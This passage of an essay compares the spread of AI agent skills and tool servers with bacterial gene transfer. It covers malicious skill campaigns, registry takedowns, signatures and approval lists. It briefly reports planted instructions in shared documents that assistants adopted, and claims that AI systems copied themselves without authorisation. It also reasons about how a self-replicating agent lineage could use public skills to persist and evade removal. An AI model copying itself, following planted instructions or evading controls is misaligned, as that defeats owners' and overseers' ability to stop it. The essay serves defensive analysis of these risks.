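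Zhu and colleagues also report 2,676 matches in which the relative contained the same pattern as the original. In one place they describe these as skills, which would be 42% of the 6,376, but in the detailed results they list them as 16% of 16,587 links between skills. The matches seem to be links, and since one skill can have several, the number of distinct skills with a matching pattern is probably below 2,676.

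A skill can match a pattern without being malicious. Most of the 938 contained code for testing websites against a common attack, which a legitimate security skill would include.

The ClawHavoc campaign is a better test because the malware is known. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that carried it, and the detector found close relatives of these with scores of 0.94 to 0.96. Only three of the links led to another skill carrying the malware, and most of the rest led to harmless versions with the same legitimate text. A registry that deleted every close relative would mainly remove harmless skills that resembled the attackers' versions.

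Tracing therefore produces a list for people to check. If they remove more listings because of it, $a$ falls, and if they warn owners of the affected versions, $\delta$ rises. But the detector can't find copies on private machines, which are the ones agents load.

### What a takedown leaves behind

ClawHub can hide, quarantine or revoke a listing and ban its publisher, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. These actions apply to the pages and tools people use to find and install skills. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the installation command downloads an archive and unpacks it into a local folder, and a separate command on the same machine deletes that folder. A takedown prevents new users from installing the skill but doesn't delete copies already installed.

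Delisting a skill can leave many copies behind. Rotifer, which offers its own skill scanner, reports that ClawHub delisted its most popular skill after 311,000 downloads. The claim comes from a page promoting Rotifer's product, and there are more downloads than agents, but even a small fraction of that number would mean many folders for owners to find and delete.

The official registry for tool servers removes even less. When its maintainers take down a server, they change its status to "deleted", but the record normally stays readable. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* explains that other catalogues decide for themselves whether to drop the server. The registry's removal policy covers spam, malware and illegal content. The maintainers won't remove a server just because it has a security vulnerability, so an unsafe server built in good faith can keep gaining users.

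In the earlier example of a skill that depended on its registry, the share of agents with the skill took about a year to fall from 15% to below 1% after delisting. If a warning led owners to delete the skill at five times the usual rate, the same fall would take about six weeks.

Registries could do more to warn users. OpenClaw's *Security* promises public disclosure when users need to protect themselves, for example after a platform failure has exposed them to malicious content. A registry that recorded who had installed each version could also directly warn users who don't read public notices, though keeping those records would reduce their privacy. Users would also need to know that deleting a skill's folder doesn't protect passwords the skill has already sent to someone else.

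### Copies, live references and pinned versions

Seddik concludes that platforms should distribute skills as versioned references instead of loose copies, because so few copies are updated when the original changes. A versioned reference records where a skill came from and which version the recipient has, so software can check for a newer one.

GitHub (2026) introduced a command in April that does much of this. When it installs a skill, it writes the source repository, the version and a code identifying the folder's contents into the header of SKILL.md. This record stays in the file when somebody copies the skill to another project. An update command searches the folders of every agent program it recognizes on the machine and compares each skill with its source. If the colleague from the earlier example had used these commands, she would have been much less likely to forget agent B's copy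 of the expense skill.

The record is ordinary text, so anyone who republishes the skill can delete or alter it. This makes it more useful to honest users keeping track of their skills than to investigators tracing stolen ones.

GitHub's command for installing skills lets a user pin a skill to one version, as does ClawHub's installation tool. Updates skip a pinned skill, so its owner has to decide to move to a new version. Pinning is safer but takes an extra step, because if the user doesn't name a version, GitHub's command installs the latest release, or the current state of the repository if there are no releases, according to GitHub's *gh skill install*.

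Suppose 1,000 agents have a skill, and about a fifth of ordinary copies are updated when the source changes, which is close to the rate Seddik measured. In the first case, an attacker takes over the publisher's account and adds a harmful step, which the publisher later removes. In the second, the skill has had a dangerous mistake since its first version, and the author corrects it. The table shows how many agents have a harmful version at each point.

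| How agents hold the skill | After the attacker's change | After the publisher reverses it | After the author corrects an old mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copies | 200 | 160 | 800 |
| Live reference | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies pinned to the first version | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The figure of 160 is based on the assumption that owners who took the harmful update are no more likely than others to take the next one. They probably are more likely, so the real number would be lower.

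When agents use a live reference, a malicious change at the source reaches all of them, and so does a later fix. Agents with pinned copies avoid the malicious change, but they keep any mistake in the copied version until their owners update it. Which is better depends on whether a bad change at the source is more likely than a bad first version, and on how soon somebody notices. In the postmark-mcp case, the attacker owned the source, so a live reference would have exposed every agent to his change without providing a fix.

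Pinning a skill to one version is perhaps the better default if the skill can send money or read private files, provided that someone regularly reviews new versions. This gives others time to discover a harmful release before the owner adopts it. But researchers took 22 days to catch the malicious skills on Skills.sh, so a week's delay would not have been enough. Waiting would also not help if every owner waited for others to try a new version first.

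GitHub also lets publishers make releases immutable, so that even an administrator can't change one after publication. Pinning such a release protects users from changes to the skill's files if an attacker later takes over the repository. GitHub calls these users "fully protected", but the release may already have been harmful when they installed it, and GitHub warns that it doesn't verify skills. Pinning also doesn't prevent changes to a web page that the skill tells the agent to read.

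Anthropic's policy for software in its directory addresses that last gap by forbidding skills that direct Claude to fetch instructions from outside sources while it works. It also forbids hidden or encoded instructions. AIR's skill would have broken the rule on fetching if its outside page contained instructions. A reviewer can look for such links before listing a skill, but may need judgement to tell instructions from reference material, since a model can treat either as something to follow.

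### Signatures, permissions and approved lists

A digital signature lets the recipient check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have taken over. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads, though the median was 25. Signatures would help because a stranger who took over a repository's name could not sign new files with the original author's key. The researchers recommended a simpler remedy, that marketplaces host the files themselves, as ClawHub does.

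Signatures can't reveal what a publisher intends. The postmark-mcp developer could have validly signed his malicious version. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) measured how much such checks catch in a small controlled test. They started from 327 harmless skills and made six types of malicious submission. Three types had problems that a mechanical check can find, such as a missing signature or a file altered after signing. The other three had misleading descriptions, hidden instructions or permissions that the task didn't require.

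| Check before admission | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and fixed rules | 52.9% | 0% |
| A language model reads the skill | 42.9% | 20% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20% |

The two checks evidently caught different submissions, so together they did far better than either alone, but they also rejected one harmless skill in five. If 1% of 10,000 submissions were malicious, the combined check would stop 92 malicious skills, let eight through and reject 1,980 harmless ones. More than 95% of the rejected skills would be harmless. A registry would need people to hear appeals, and useful skills would spread more slowly. The researchers made the malicious skills themselves, so real attackers who adapt to the check may get more than 7.9% of their skills through.

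Permission limits can make a harmful skill ineffective without removing it. An agent that can't run programs can't carry out an instruction to install malware, but it can still hold the skill's folder and pass it on, so $\beta$ may stay the same while fewer agents suffer damage. Limits can also lower $\beta$ if they block spreading, for example by preventing an agent from changing its own instructions or posting files without approval.

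Limiting a skill's permissions may not prevent harm, because a harmful act may need only the permissions that the skill's legitimate function requires. Restricting postmark-mcp to sending emails would not have stopped its developer from receiving them. A limit on recipients might have helped, but few owners would think to set one for a tool that had to email new customers.

A company can also decide in advance which skills and servers its agents may use. In *Introducing the MCP Registry*, the Model Context Protocol project expects companies with strict security needs to run private registries that draw on the official one. A company can add its own scan results to such a registry and leave out anything it hasn't approved. Its agents then adopt public skills and servers only as fast as the company approves them. Enforcing the approved list also keeps unreviewed downloads from giving copies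 of a vetted agent different capabilities.

The agents' software has to enforce a company's list of approved skills and tool servers, since an employee can otherwise copy a skill folder from GitHub or from a friend. The benefit of a list is clearest for skills, because the company can approve one exact version and store it. Approval means less for a remote tool server, which its owner can change afterwards. Measurements of how well such lists work are lacking.

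## How well the comparison with gene transfer holds for self-replicating agents

The comparison with gene transfer is older than the SKILL.md format. In April 2025, six months before Anthropic introduced skills, Li and colleagues published an early version of SkillFlow that worked quite differently from their later search system. An agent that lacked a function looked up which other agent had it and requested it over the network. The other agent sent back the function's code as plain text, and the first agent added the code to its own and restarted. Li and colleagues compared this with lateral (or horizontal) gene transfer. In their view, skills make an agent fitter where tasks call for them, much as a resistance gene helps a bacterium where there are antibiotics.

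One test of the idea used a calendar agent that could acquire functions, such as traffic forecasts, from two other agents. By the last round, it took 46.4% less time than an agent that had to ask the others for the information every time. But all three agents ran on the same small model in the same experiment, so the test had no barriers like those that separate bacterial species.

| Point of comparison | Bacteria | Agents | How close the match is |
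|---|---|---|---|
| Unit transferred | A stretch of DNA, often on a plasmid | A skill folder, a package or the address of a tool server | Close for files, poor for live references |
| Route | Loose DNA, contact between cells, or a virus | Usually a download from a catalogue or repository, sometimes a document or message | Loose |
| Barriers | Enzymes that cut foreign DNA; missing partner proteins; incompatible plasmids | Scans, permissions and approved lists; missing tools; a model too weak for the procedure | Fairly close |
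| Cost to the host | Energy, slower growth, disrupted functions | Space in the context window, worse results on some tasks, stolen data | Loose, because the owner often bears the cost |
| Inheritance afterwards | Daughter cells usually get the gene | Copies get the skill if its folder travels with them | Close |
| Who selects | Nobody; carriers of useful genes leave more descendants | Owners, marketplaces, attackers and sometimes agents | Poor |

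A remote tool server is hard to place in this scheme because the agent never receives the code. An agent that depends on one is more like a bacterium that lives on a nutrient its neighbour releases. It loses the capability when the server shuts down, as the bacterium starves when its neighbour dies.

Gene transfer and skill sharing also differ in who bears the consequences. LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) explains that gene transfer brings new traits quickly but can also disrupt the cell, so the bacterium itself benefits or suffers. A skill that steals passwords harms the agent's owner, while the agent carries on as before.

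### Restriction enzymes and approved lists

Many bacteria make restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at a particular short sequence. EcoRI, for example, cuts at GAATTC. The cell protects its own DNA with a second enzyme, which attaches a small chemical group to the same sites and so prevents the restriction enzyme from cutting there. Foreign DNA usually arrives without these marks, so the restriction enzyme cuts it up.

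The defence works better against long pieces of DNA than short ones. In a random sequence, a given run of six letters occurs about once every $4^6 = 4{,}096$ base pairs. A plasmid of 400,000 base pairs would contain roughly 100 such sites, but one of 1,000 base pairs would have a 78% chance of containing none.

A restriction enzyme responds to where DNA came from, not what it does. It will destroy a useful gene from a cell with different marks and admit a harmful one from a cell with the same marks. Signatures and approved lists have the same weakness when they verify only a skill's publisher. Mistakes can also spread in similar ways. If a virus's DNA escapes cutting, the cell's own marking enzyme marks the new copies, which can then infect other cells of that strain unhindered. If a company approves a harmful skill by mistake, all its agents can install it without another check.

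Scanners that compare files with known malware are closer to a different bacterial defence, CRISPR. A cell with CRISPR stores short pieces of DNA from past invaders and cuts incoming DNA that matches them. Neither these scanners nor CRISPR can recognise a wholly new invader. However, a registry can give all its users a new malware signature on the same day, whereas a bacterium mostly passes its stored pieces to its own descendants.

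### Genes and skills with many connections

A gene that gets past a cell's defences may still be useless there, because many proteins work only together with others. The complexity hypothesis holds that a gene is less likely to transfer successfully if its product interacts with many of the host's own. According to *Evolution of the connectivity and indispensability of a transferable gene*, biologists first proposed it to explain why informational genes seemed to move between lineages less often than operational genes. Informational genes help a cell read and copy its genes, while operational genes carry out more basic functions, such as those of many enzymes. Informational genes often make parts of large molecular machines, and a part from one cell may not fit another cell's machine.

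Some good evidence supports this. Wellner, Lurie and Gophna (2007) found in *Complexity, connectivity, and duplicability as barriers to lateral gene transfer* that transferred genes take part in fewer interactions between proteins. *Dimensions of Horizontal Gene Transfer in Eukaryotic Microbial Pathogens* reports that in the parasite *Trichomonas vaginalis*, which is not a bacterium, only 2% of the 152 horizontally transferred genes were informational, while 65% coded for metabolic enzymes.

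But biologists disagree about how much connections matter by themselves. *Gene transferability and sociality do not correlate with gene connectivity* (2022) reports no correlation. *Empirical Evidence That Complexity Limits Horizontal Gene Transfer* (2023) supports the narrower claim that connections do most harm when the donor's version of a gene differs greatly from the recipient's. A well-connected gene from a close relative may work well because its partners are nearly the same in both organisms.

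The narrower claim fits skills well. Besides a capable model, the expense skill needs Python, permission to run programs and a source of exchange rates. As an invented example, suppose each of these three is available to 95% of agents similar to the one the skill came from, but to only 60% of a more distant group. If they occur independently, about 86% of the similar agents have all three, compared with 22% of the distant ones. For a skill with a single requirement, the share would drop only from 95% to 60%. A change of agent program should therefore be more likely to stop a skill from working if it has many requirements.

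Skills are also harder to get rid of than genes. A gene that does nothing for its new host tends to decay or disappear, but a skill that can't run may stay intact in its folder for years, where people can still copy it.

### Genetic elements that spread at their host's expense

Some DNA spreads without helping its host. *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans* (Wierzbicki, Pianezza and colleagues, 2025) describes transposable elements, short sequences that copy themselves within a genome. Almost every animal, plant and fungus examined has them, and most of their insertions probably do harm.

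Sexual reproduction helps explain how they can spread anyway. A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to half its offspring. If an element has copied itself to three unlinked places, the share of offspring that inherit at least one copy is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{7}{8}$$

Suppose the element is rare, so carriers mate with non-carriers, and each pair leaves two surviving offspring. An ordinary gene then reaches an average of one offspring per carrier and stays just as rare, but the element reaches 1.75. As long as it keeps copying itself in every generation, it can spread even if carriers have up to 43% fewer offspring than other animals.

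Hosts evolve defences, often small RNA molecules that silence the element. Silenced copies slowly accumulate mutations and lose the ability to multiply. Wierzbicki and colleagues explain that an element can escape this decay by jumping to a new species, where it multiplies until that species silences it too.

Few skills do anything like this, because most contain no instruction to copy themselves. The nearest equivalents are the experimental worm for OpenClaw agents and the instructions that assistants wrote into shared documents. An ordinary useless skill is more like a gene that happens to sit next to a valuable one on a plasmid. People copy whole catalogues, so an unwanted skill can spread along with thirty wanted ones. It causes little trouble, so people have little reason to remove it.

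### Two biological spreads with dates

Colistin is an antibiotic that doctors keep for infections few other drugs can treat. Until 2015, the only known resistance to it came from changes in a bacterium's chromosome, which rarely move to other bacteria. That year, researchers reported *mcr-1*, a resistance gene on a plasmid, in a bacterium collected in China in 2011.

Wang, van Dorp and colleagues (2018), in *The global distribution and spread of the mobilized colistin resistance gene mcr-1*, compared the DNA around the mcr-1 gene in 457 bacterial samples from 31 countries. All the copies seem to descend from one event, in which a transposable element picked up the gene. The researchers used mutation counts to date this event to about 2006 (likely range 2002 to 2008). The element could then jump between plasmids, but after settling in one it often lost the ends it needed for jumping. By the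 time of the study, the gene was in eight species and on 13 types of plasmid. It had been spreading for about nine years before anyone reported it, and *mcr‐Mediated Colistin Resistance in Escherichia coli* (2026) reports that it was in more than 50 countries within a few years of its discovery.

A skill inside a plugin inside a repository is fairly similar to a gene inside a transposable element inside a plasmid inside a bacterium, because each layer can move separately. Some plasmids carried the resistance gene *mcr-1* together with genes for resistance to other drugs. Treatment with one of those drugs would favour *mcr-1* too, much as demand for one skill in a catalogue spreads the rest.

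The second example is the spread of the P element, a transposable element in fruit flies. It crossed into *Drosophila melanogaster*, the usual laboratory species, from a distant relative, *D. willistoni*. According to *Genetic exchange in eukaryotes through horizontal transfer*, the two species' P elements differ by a single letter of DNA, although the species separated 54 million years ago. No *D. melanogaster* strain collected before 1950 has any trace of the P element.

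*Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion* (Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt, 2016) dates this spread and a later one. In *D. melanogaster*, the earliest fly found with the element dates from 1954, and most wild strains had it by 1974. Its relative *D. simulans* stayed free of it for decades. The researchers tested 631 *D. simulans* samples collected from 54 locations between 1984 and 2014. The element first appeared in samples from 2006 and was in nearly all of those from 2013 onwards, so it spread through *D. simulans* in about seven years, compared with twenty in *D. melanogaster*.

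The element spread even though it does serious harm. When males with the element mate with females from strains without it, many of their daughters have malformed ovaries. In the first set of crosses between *D. simulans* strains from Georgia and Madagascar, 36 of 93 showed this effect. Later strains often resisted it. Of the 48 resistant strains, 18 had only fragments of the element, which were apparently enough for the flies to recognise and silence the complete version.

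These speeds can't be compared directly with those of skills. The P element figures approximate a share of the population, $p$ in the earlier equation. If the element went from 1% to 99% of *D. simulans* in seven years, its odds doubled about every six months. The *mcr-1* study includes only bacteria that have the gene, so it shows how far the gene travelled but not how common it became. For the skills in the Skills.sh campaign, there are only install counts, with no total population to divide them by.

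The mechanisms also differ. The P element spread by horizontal transfer only when it jumped into a new species. Within each species it spread by mating, at most once per generation, and wild flies may have 10 to 20 generations a year. A skill on a trending list can gain thousands of installs within one fly generation, without any carrier passing it on.

People also sped up the spread in both biological cases. Wang and colleagues suspect trade in animals and meat, and Hill and colleagues mention the growing trade in fruit. Transport may have mattered more than biology. *Tracking a recent horizontal transfer event* (Nascimento, Silva and colleagues, 2020) reports no P element in South American samples of *D. simulans* from 2002 to 2009, but finds it in every fly tested from five places in Brazil in 2018 and 2019.

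### Searching, reading and rewriting

A bacterium takes up whatever DNA it encounters and can't search for a gene it needs. If one cell in a billion happens to acquire resistance, that cell survives the antibiotic. An agent that fails at a task can describe what it lacks and search for it, so it doesn't need a billion failures for each success. The search may still fail, as it did when SkillFlow's later version found no skills that improved results on Terminal-Bench.

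An agent can also read a skill before using it, replace the name of a missing tool, and leave out a step that looks suspicious. Cells copy and edit DNA, but they can't predict what a gene will do. Agents' ability to inspect and adapt skills should make the barriers to transfer lower between agent programs than between species, at least for agents with strong models.

However, reading carries its own risk. Foreign DNA does nothing to a cell until the cell starts making something from it, but text can affect an agent as soon as it enters the context window. In the experiments with shared documents, reading the planted instructions was usually enough for an assistant to adopt the attacker's goal. An agent that inspects skills by reading them is therefore exposed to even the ones it rejects, unless something separates inspection from use.

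The third difference is that agents depend on catalogues run by people, such as GitHub, ClawHub and the official registry for tool servers. The operators can change what these catalogues offer from one day to the next, whereas nobody runs the pool of genes that bacteria draw from.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on what they call evolvable AI. The abstract, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and whatever spreads or evades control becomes more common.

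Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* presents gene transfer as a reason that AI could evolve faster than organisms. In this argument, a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find and incorporate code that provides them. Bacteria do something similar when they copy resistance genes that other lineages have already evolved, instead of waiting for the right mutations of their own. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the paper also makes a comparison with cancers, which use developmental programs already present in the host's genome.

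The paper's evidence on ecosystems comes partly from Tierra, a simulation that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites, which skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Their hosts evolved resistance, and new parasites then exploited the old ones. Nobody had programmed these behaviours. But Ray's programs could copy themselves from the start, and they never left the simulation. Tierra is therefore good evidence of what happens once programs replicate freely, but it provides little evidence of how close current agents are to doing so.

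The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks self-replicating agents are not near. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems get copied and mostly choose obedient and helpful ones. He considers the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of programming agents that rewrite themselves, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite as a step towards an ecosystem. Which agents produce new versions depends largely on their scores on coding benchmarks that people chose.

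Müller and his co-authors had partly anticipated this, writing that when anyone can download and modify models, many different users shape what succeeds, which looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that these users are still breeders, however many there are. Farmers and dog owners bred animals for thousands of years without a central plan. A criminal who selects an AI for attacking computers is also a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's purposes.

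Another disagreement is about which traits people breed for. The paper points out that bearing larger fruit or giving more milk doesn't help a plant or an animal escape, whereas breeding AI for intelligence may weaken the advantage that lets people control it. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In his view, a drive for self-preservation has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example seems to me a weak analogy for general agents, because a chess program only chooses moves on a board, while an agent may have shell access and a login.

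Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their position in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026). They argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it makes an ecosystem possible. Because the damage could include the collapse of society, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

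Boudry is not persuaded in *What Does AI Want?*. He notes that breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. He objects that precaution has downsides too, such as the delays to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Still, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and accepts that they would be hard to eradicate once released. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. The dispute is therefore mostly about how close an ecosystem of such agents is and how bad it would be.

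The evidence on skills partly supports both positions. People choose most skills, as Boudry would expect, but they often choose by rank or copy a whole catalogue, so a skill can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what its users want. Researchers deliberately selected the instructions that spread through shared documents, testing different wordings until one spread. The instructions then spread as they might in an ecosystem, without any person choosing to pass them on.

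Borrowing also supports the claim about speed better than the claim about motives. Within minutes, a skill can give an agent a procedure that its lineage would never have developed. It is much less clear that an agent could acquire a lasting drive to survive this way. A file can contain an instruction to stay running, but the model may refuse to follow it, and an owner can delete the file.

### Thresholds for a lineage

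Regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until somebody defines it in terms they can check. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that they assess five properties of an agent together with the software around it:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
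- how it can vary, for instance by rewriting itself or making new tools
- what selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, sales or success at evading controls
- what it can reach, such as browsers, cloud servers or robots

An ordinary OpenClaw agent with public skills has most of these properties to some degree. Its files persist in copies, it can edit its own instructions, owners keep the agents that serve them well, and it may have a browser and a command line. It usually lacks the first property, because a person sets up each copy.

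Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memories and tool libraries. They would also forbid agents to acquire cloud resources or deploy themselves without supervision, and would have developers sign each variant so that they could revoke it. These rules are clear but set no numerical limits. One possible measure is the average number of working copies an agent starts without approval before someone stops it, which is a reproduction number for agents.

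Their list doesn't mention capabilities taken from unrelated agents, although these could count as a source of variation. A family tree shows which agent descends from which, but if an agent took a skill from an unrelated one, an investigator also needs a record of the skill's source, version and date.

### What public skills would give a self-replicating lineage

Neither side of the debate describes a population of agents that reproduces and evolves in the wild. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper said that known agents could not fully self-replicate and that people still maintained them. The July reply goes further on self-copying but says that evolvable systems "may just be at the first steps". The agents that METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI shared files and methods, but OpenAI had started them and none descended from another. An agent copying itself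 in a test is also far from a population whose copies survive, vary and make further copies.

We can therefore only infer how public skills would affect such a population. Suppose an agent can start copies of itself without a person's help and can read the public catalogues. It would have access to procedures that people had written for almost any kind of office or programming work. Each copy could start with very few files, because it could download what it needed. A published skill would be available to every running copy in the lineage, whereas a skill that one copy worked out in private would reach only that copy's descendants.

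Sharing would matter most for abilities that require several separate discoveries. Suppose a lineage needs three procedures to persist, and one lineage in a thousand discovers any given one. If lineages never borrow and the discoveries are independent, only about one in a billion will have all three. If strangers have already published the procedures, a single lineage can collect them in an afternoon. The analogy with antibiotic resistance seems most apt for abilities of this kind.

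The lineage could not get everything it needs by reading skills. It would still need computers to run on, and either a model it could run itself or paid access to someone else's. A skill can explain how to rent a server, but the lineage would need money to pay for it. It would also need logins, which OpenClaw keeps outside the workspace, and permission to use them.

Whether better instructions help depends on what limits the lineage. If each agent attempts four copies before somebody shuts it down and 20% of attempts succeed, it leaves 0.8 successors on average and the lineage dies out. A skill that raised the success rate to 30% would bring the average to 1.2, enough for the lineage to grow. But if every attempt fails for lack of money, better instructions would leave the average at zero.

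The lineage would also face the dangers that owners face now. It might download a malicious skill that stole its keys or used its servers for someone else's purposes, much as Tierra's parasites lived off their neighbours. It could take longer to notice this because no owner would be watching the bills.

### Removing a lineage, a skill or a source

If investigators shut down every agent in such a lineage, its skills would probably survive. Suppose 1,000 agents have a harmful skill and 50 of them belong to the lineage. Removing those 50 leaves 950 agents with the skill, as well as the repository the skill came from. Anything the lineage had published would also remain, and an unrelated agent could pick it up later.

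Doctors face the same problem with *mcr-1*. Killing one strain of bacteria leaves the gene in other strains and species. *Genetic Analysis of mcr-1-Carrying Plasmids From Gram-Negative Bacteria* reports evidence from a Dutch hospital that plasmids with the gene had passed between species and within individual patients. *Mobile Genetic Elements as Central Drivers of Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) finds very similar plasmids in people, livestock and food, which suggests that the gene moved between bacteria instead of spreading with one successful strain. China and Brazil have banned colistin in farming, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this will contain the gene, because it can spread in hospitals even where nobody uses the drug.

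Conversely, deleting a skill everywhere would leave the lineage running without that ability. A response to a self-replicating lineage would therefore have to deal with the agents and their skills separately.

Public catalogues give people trying to stop self-replicating agents an advantage that doctors fighting bacteria don't have, because a lineage that depends on public skills has to keep contacting the sites that host them. The sites' operators could withdraw a harmful skill for all visitors at once, block an address that downloads it thousands of times, and keep logs that help investigators find the agents. The advantage would be greatest with remote tool servers, whose owners could cut off the lineage's access completely.

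It would shrink if the lineage stored its downloads. Blocking would also be difficult where anyone can read a repository without logging in, because a lineage's downloads could look like those of ordinary users. And agents could bypass catalogues by sending skills directly to each other, as they did in the April 2025 version of SkillFlow. Each of those agents kept its own register of who had which skill, so no operator could have withdrawn a skill from all of them. Li and colleagues expected direct exchange and central marketplaces to coexist, with marketplaces protecting better against malicious code.

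Partial controls can also make the remaining problem harder. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn, and Boudry agrees, that any imperfect attempt to contain evolving AI will favour variants that get around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a scanner blocks nine out of ten harmful versions of a skill, others will copy the tenth. This happens even without self-replicating agents, because attackers can test their skills against a public scanner before they publish. An operator who can withdraw a skill after publication has a second chance to stop it, if somebody notices in time.
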